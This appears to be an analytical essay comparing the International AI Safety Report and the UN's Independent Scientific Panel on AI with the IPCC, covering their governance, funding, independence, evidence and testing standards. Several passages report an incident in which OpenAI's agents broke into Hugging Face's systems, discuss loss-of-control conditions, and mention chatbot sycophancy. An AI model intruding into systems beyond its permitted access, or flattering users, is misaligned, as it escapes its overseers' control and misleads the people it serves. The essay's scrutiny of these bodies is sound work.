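The British government commissioned the report at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, chose Bengio to lead it and provided the staff. An interim version came out in May 2024. The UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* dates the first full edition to January 2025, just before a summit in France. The second and latest edition appeared in February 2026, and a shorter update came out between editions.

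Governments advise the writers but don't approve the text. The members they nominate to the advisory panel can comment on drafts and record a dissent. The Irish member did so in 2024, objecting that the interim report's tone was "excessively negative". *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes other limits of that first round. The round covered only the risks of advanced AI, although many countries care at least as much about the benefits. Most of the few dozen countries involved were rich. Britain set the procedures alone and gave the chair full editorial control.

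### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the second body by consensus in August 2025. According to the panel's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 places. The Secretary-General proposed a list, and the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. No country may have more than two members. The panel covers only non-military AI, and neither the UN nor its member governments review or approve its findings.

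The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its first report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. In the report, published in July 2026, the panel (2026) thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy, for money and other support. The report is preliminary, and the panel left wider consultation with outside experts for later. Its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* web page.

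The panel's latest publication is a brief on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's press release of September 21, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), summarizes the brief. In it, Bengio explains that researchers had long identified three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three were present in the July incident. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

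| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Governments and organizations nominate authors, and a bureau of experts selects them | Britain chose the chair; 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who pays | Voluntary contributors | Mainly Britain, as host | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
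| Who comments on drafts | Outside experts and governments | The nominated advisers, and senior advisers from universities, civil society, industry and government | The members, who may consult outsiders informally |
| Do governments approve the text? | Yes, line by line for the summary | No | No |
| How often it reports | Every five to seven years | About once a year, with updates | Once a year, with briefs |

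### One report or several

Supporters of the UN panel want all governments to argue from the same evidence. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said of its first report, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand." The panel points out that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models, and that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. A common report gives those countries' governments the same assessment that the US and Chinese governments receive.

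The panel's supporters still wanted different things from it. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* records that Britain stressed independence and scientific rigor, while China wanted the panel to treat helping countries build their own AI abilities as a core issue. Ukraine worried about a conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

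Pouget and colleagues argued in 2024 that no single body could satisfy everyone. Including more countries wins political support but slows the work. A broad scope attracts countries that care about economic benefits but gives governments more to disagree about. A report that relies on peer-reviewed papers misses the newest results, many of which companies don't publish. Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would spend several years on a broad one that governments helped to write, much as they do at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a narrower one every year on the risks of advanced AI, perhaps under the OECD or the International Science Council.

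There are two reports, both controlled by scientists and published about once a year. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and nominating its experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise in which an advisory council could amend and approve the report by a two-thirds majority.

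Under the UN's choice, no government can block a sentence, which protects the panel from the kind of deadlock that has held up the IPCC's seventh assessment. But because governments haven't agreed to the text, a delegation that dislikes a finding about its own country's AI companies can ignore it without contradicting anything it approved. The two-thirds rule would have removed the single-country veto and committed the governments that voted for the text, but not those that were outvoted.

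The UN's committee on atomic radiation has kept its authority without line-by-line approval, but Pouget and colleagues doubted that its model would suit AI. Radiation science is fairly stable, and the committee does not assess the economic benefits of nuclear technology, while the AI panel has to cover those of AI.

The two AI reports also overlap, so a conclusion that appears in both has not necessarily been confirmed independently. Both involve Bengio, and they share evidence. The UN panel repeatedly cites the Safety Report, including for the "evidence dilemma" that both describe. It also takes its chart of test scores from Epoch AI and cites METR for how fast the length of tasks that AI can complete is growing.

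### The case against an IPCC for AI

After the 2023 summit, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, published *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*. The paper describes critics' complaints that the IPCC stresses risks and plays down good news, that its scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments can fill author teams with people who share their ideology. It also warns that companies might one day need an AI panel's approval before selling their models.

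The last fear has not come true so far, since neither body has regulatory power. The charge of pessimism is harder to settle. Galiani and colleagues found that IPCC summaries lean slightly toward the severe end of the evidence, but other researchers think the IPCC is too cautious.

Conformity seems the most serious of these complaints for AI, because Yoshua Bengio leads both reports. Two days after the panel published its brief, he called uncontrolled AI an "unprecedented threat" in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* and said that the leading companies had no convincing technical solutions. The panel is supposed to avoid prescribing policy. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) campaigns and still produces numbers that its opponents use, but an assessment involves far more judgment than a warhead count. Someone who thinks Bengio exaggerates the danger has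 an easy reason to discount both reports.

### Criticism of the UN panel's first report

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) published *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* a week after the report came out. They are not hostile to the project, and Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Their first complaint was that the panel named its donors without disclosing how much each gave or on what conditions, and published no declarations of its members' interests. Oweke had noted in June that four of the 40 members worked mainly for large American technology companies.

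The panel's *FAQ*, which predates this criticism, partly addresses it. Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. But outsiders can't read the disclosures, which Tucker and colleagues object to. They prefer the European Medicines Agency's practice of putting each expert's disclosure form in a searchable database. The IPCC wouldn't meet that standard either, because a committee reviews its authors' disclosures in confidence.

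In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties don't prove that anyone changed a finding, and the brief on OpenAI's agents four days earlier was critical. Still, publishing the disclosures would have let readers judge for themselves.

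The second complaint was that the panel hid disagreement. Its mandate is to document both consensus and dispute, but it offered a "broad consensus" and added that no member was expected to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues wanted to see the competing views and how confident the panel was in each. The complaint is partly fair, because the panel doesn't reveal where its own members disagreed or grade its confidence on a fixed scale as the IPCC does. But it does report conflicting studies. One found a 15% relative fall in employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI, while another found almost no effect in Denmark. The panel also lists questions it can't yet answer.

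Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's language leaves out human responsibility. In 2019 the OECD defined AI as working toward "human-defined objectives". The UN panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor people. The panel also writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users. Salvaggio replies that companies trained the chatbots in ways that strengthened this habit and then released them. The IPCC, by contrast, states plainly that human activity causes global warming.

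Salvaggio overstates how much the report leaves companies out. One section explains that private firms decide what data to train on, which safeguards to use and when to release a model. But the omission that bothered Salvaggio recurred in September, when the panel's press release about the break-in concluded that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". That sentence doesn't identify who overlooked them, which a regulator would want to know when deciding whom to hold responsible.

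### Evidence that companies hold

IPCC authors work mainly from a large body of peer-reviewed research, and anyone can download the model output behind much of it. Authors who assess AI can't rely on journals in the same way. Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the Safety Report does not require peer review. Its writers pick sources for their originality, impact and openness about methods and limitations. This lets them use new work, but readers have to trust them to do some of the checking that journal reviewers would have done.

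Much of the most important evidence is unpublished. Developers can see how their systems behave in use, but the UN panel notes that the test data government experts receive is mostly what developers choose to share. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, claimed too much when he called its findings "independently verified" in a UN press release, because the panel reviewed existing research and ran no tests of its own.

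Tucker and colleagues noticed the same problem. The panel warns against letting companies assess themselves, but relies on test scores and trends from developers or organizations close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this. Describing METR as close to developers is a little unfair, since it takes no money from AI companies, but it does depend on them for early access to models.

Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries collect confidential data from several companies and publish it in combined or anonymous form. Governments' AI institutes seemed well placed to do this. Assessors would have more data, but readers would have to trust the intermediary, as they trust METR when a company has redacted its evidence.

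### Results that age in months

The IPCC's estimate of 2.7°C was still useful several years after governments approved it. In July 2026 the UN's AI panel reported a best score of 88% on FrontierMath's first three tiers, and OpenAI has since reported 98% on the hardest tier. The panel also expected that AI agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. By November, one agent had reached METR tasks that take people about a work week.

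Some findings stay true for longer. For example, companies controlled most of the evidence in 2024 and still do. An assessment of AI can last longer if it starts with such findings and puts the scores on a web page that is kept up to date.

The panel also publishes thematic briefs. It published its brief on the break-in about two months after the event, far faster than the IPCC could have. Oweke points out that these briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the panel released this one as an advance unedited version. Even the July report shows signs of haste, since its reference list includes one OECD study three times. The duplicates are harmless, but a hurried review could also miss something like the IPCC's glacier error, which got through a much slower process.

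### No shared physics

Climate models differ in how they simulate clouds, but they are all based on the same physical laws of energy and air movement. Physical theory and past temperatures helped the IPCC correct for the CMIP6 models that projected too much warming, but an AI assessment panel has little evidence on which to base such a correction. Researchers can predict fairly well how much better a language model will get at predicting text when it is trained with more compute, but not which useful or dangerous skills it will gain.

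Most forecasts of AI abilities therefore extend a trend. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of software tasks leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. Over two years, the length would grow about 11-fold at the slower rate and 64-fold at the faster one. The panel has no accepted theory for predicting which rate will continue, or whether either will.

Climate projections also depend on guesses about emissions, but scientists can test the physics separately from those guesses. AI forecasts depend on how much people choose to invest, and nobody yet has a reliable rule for predicting what that investment will produce.

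Bommasani thinks AI researchers should work directly on reaching agreement. The Safety Report gathers evidence and records existing consensus, but Bommasani argues that nobody is responsible for building new consensus. The paper, written before the UN panel existed, proposes giving that job to NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, which received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. Companies help fund NeurIPS and many of their researchers attend, so independence would be a concern there too. A well-run debate can also show why experts disagree about future AI without producing a theory that settles the disagreement.

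### Common experiments for AI

CMIP lets researchers compare climate models because each group runs the same experiments, whereas AI testers often run different ones. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task in a test, a tester who allows one attempt per task will report a score of about 50%. One who allows three attempts and counts the best will report about 87.5%, if the attempts are independent. Both scores are correct, but a reader comparing them might conclude that the testers tested different models.

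A shared protocol would standardize the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget. A common archive would keep the full record of each run, so that critics could check for faulty scoring or cheating. The UN panel says that countries lack comparable standards for evaluating AI, and suggests that international bodies such as the UN could help coordinate safety benchmarks.

Some parts of a similar system for AI already exist. In 2024, Britain's AI institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. That November, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried out joint testing on Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI gathers scores for many models in one place, and METR publishes its analysis code and data. To track harm after release, the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep databases of AI incidents. None of these yet combines a fixed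 set of experiments, regular participation by many testers and a full archive, as CMIP does.

Limited money and staff time are one obstacle. CMIP's organizers accept a new set of experiments only when enough modeling centers commit to running it, and AI institutes could adopt a similar rule. They could start with public models, which they can test without a developer's permission.

Openness is the harder problem because publishing AI test questions can spoil the test, which doesn't happen with climate experiments, and records of hacking tests could help attackers. The institutes could keep tasks private while they are in use, then replace them and publish the safe ones with every model's results. Outsiders would then check the scores a year or two late, much as FAS had to wait for the American government to release its warhead totals.
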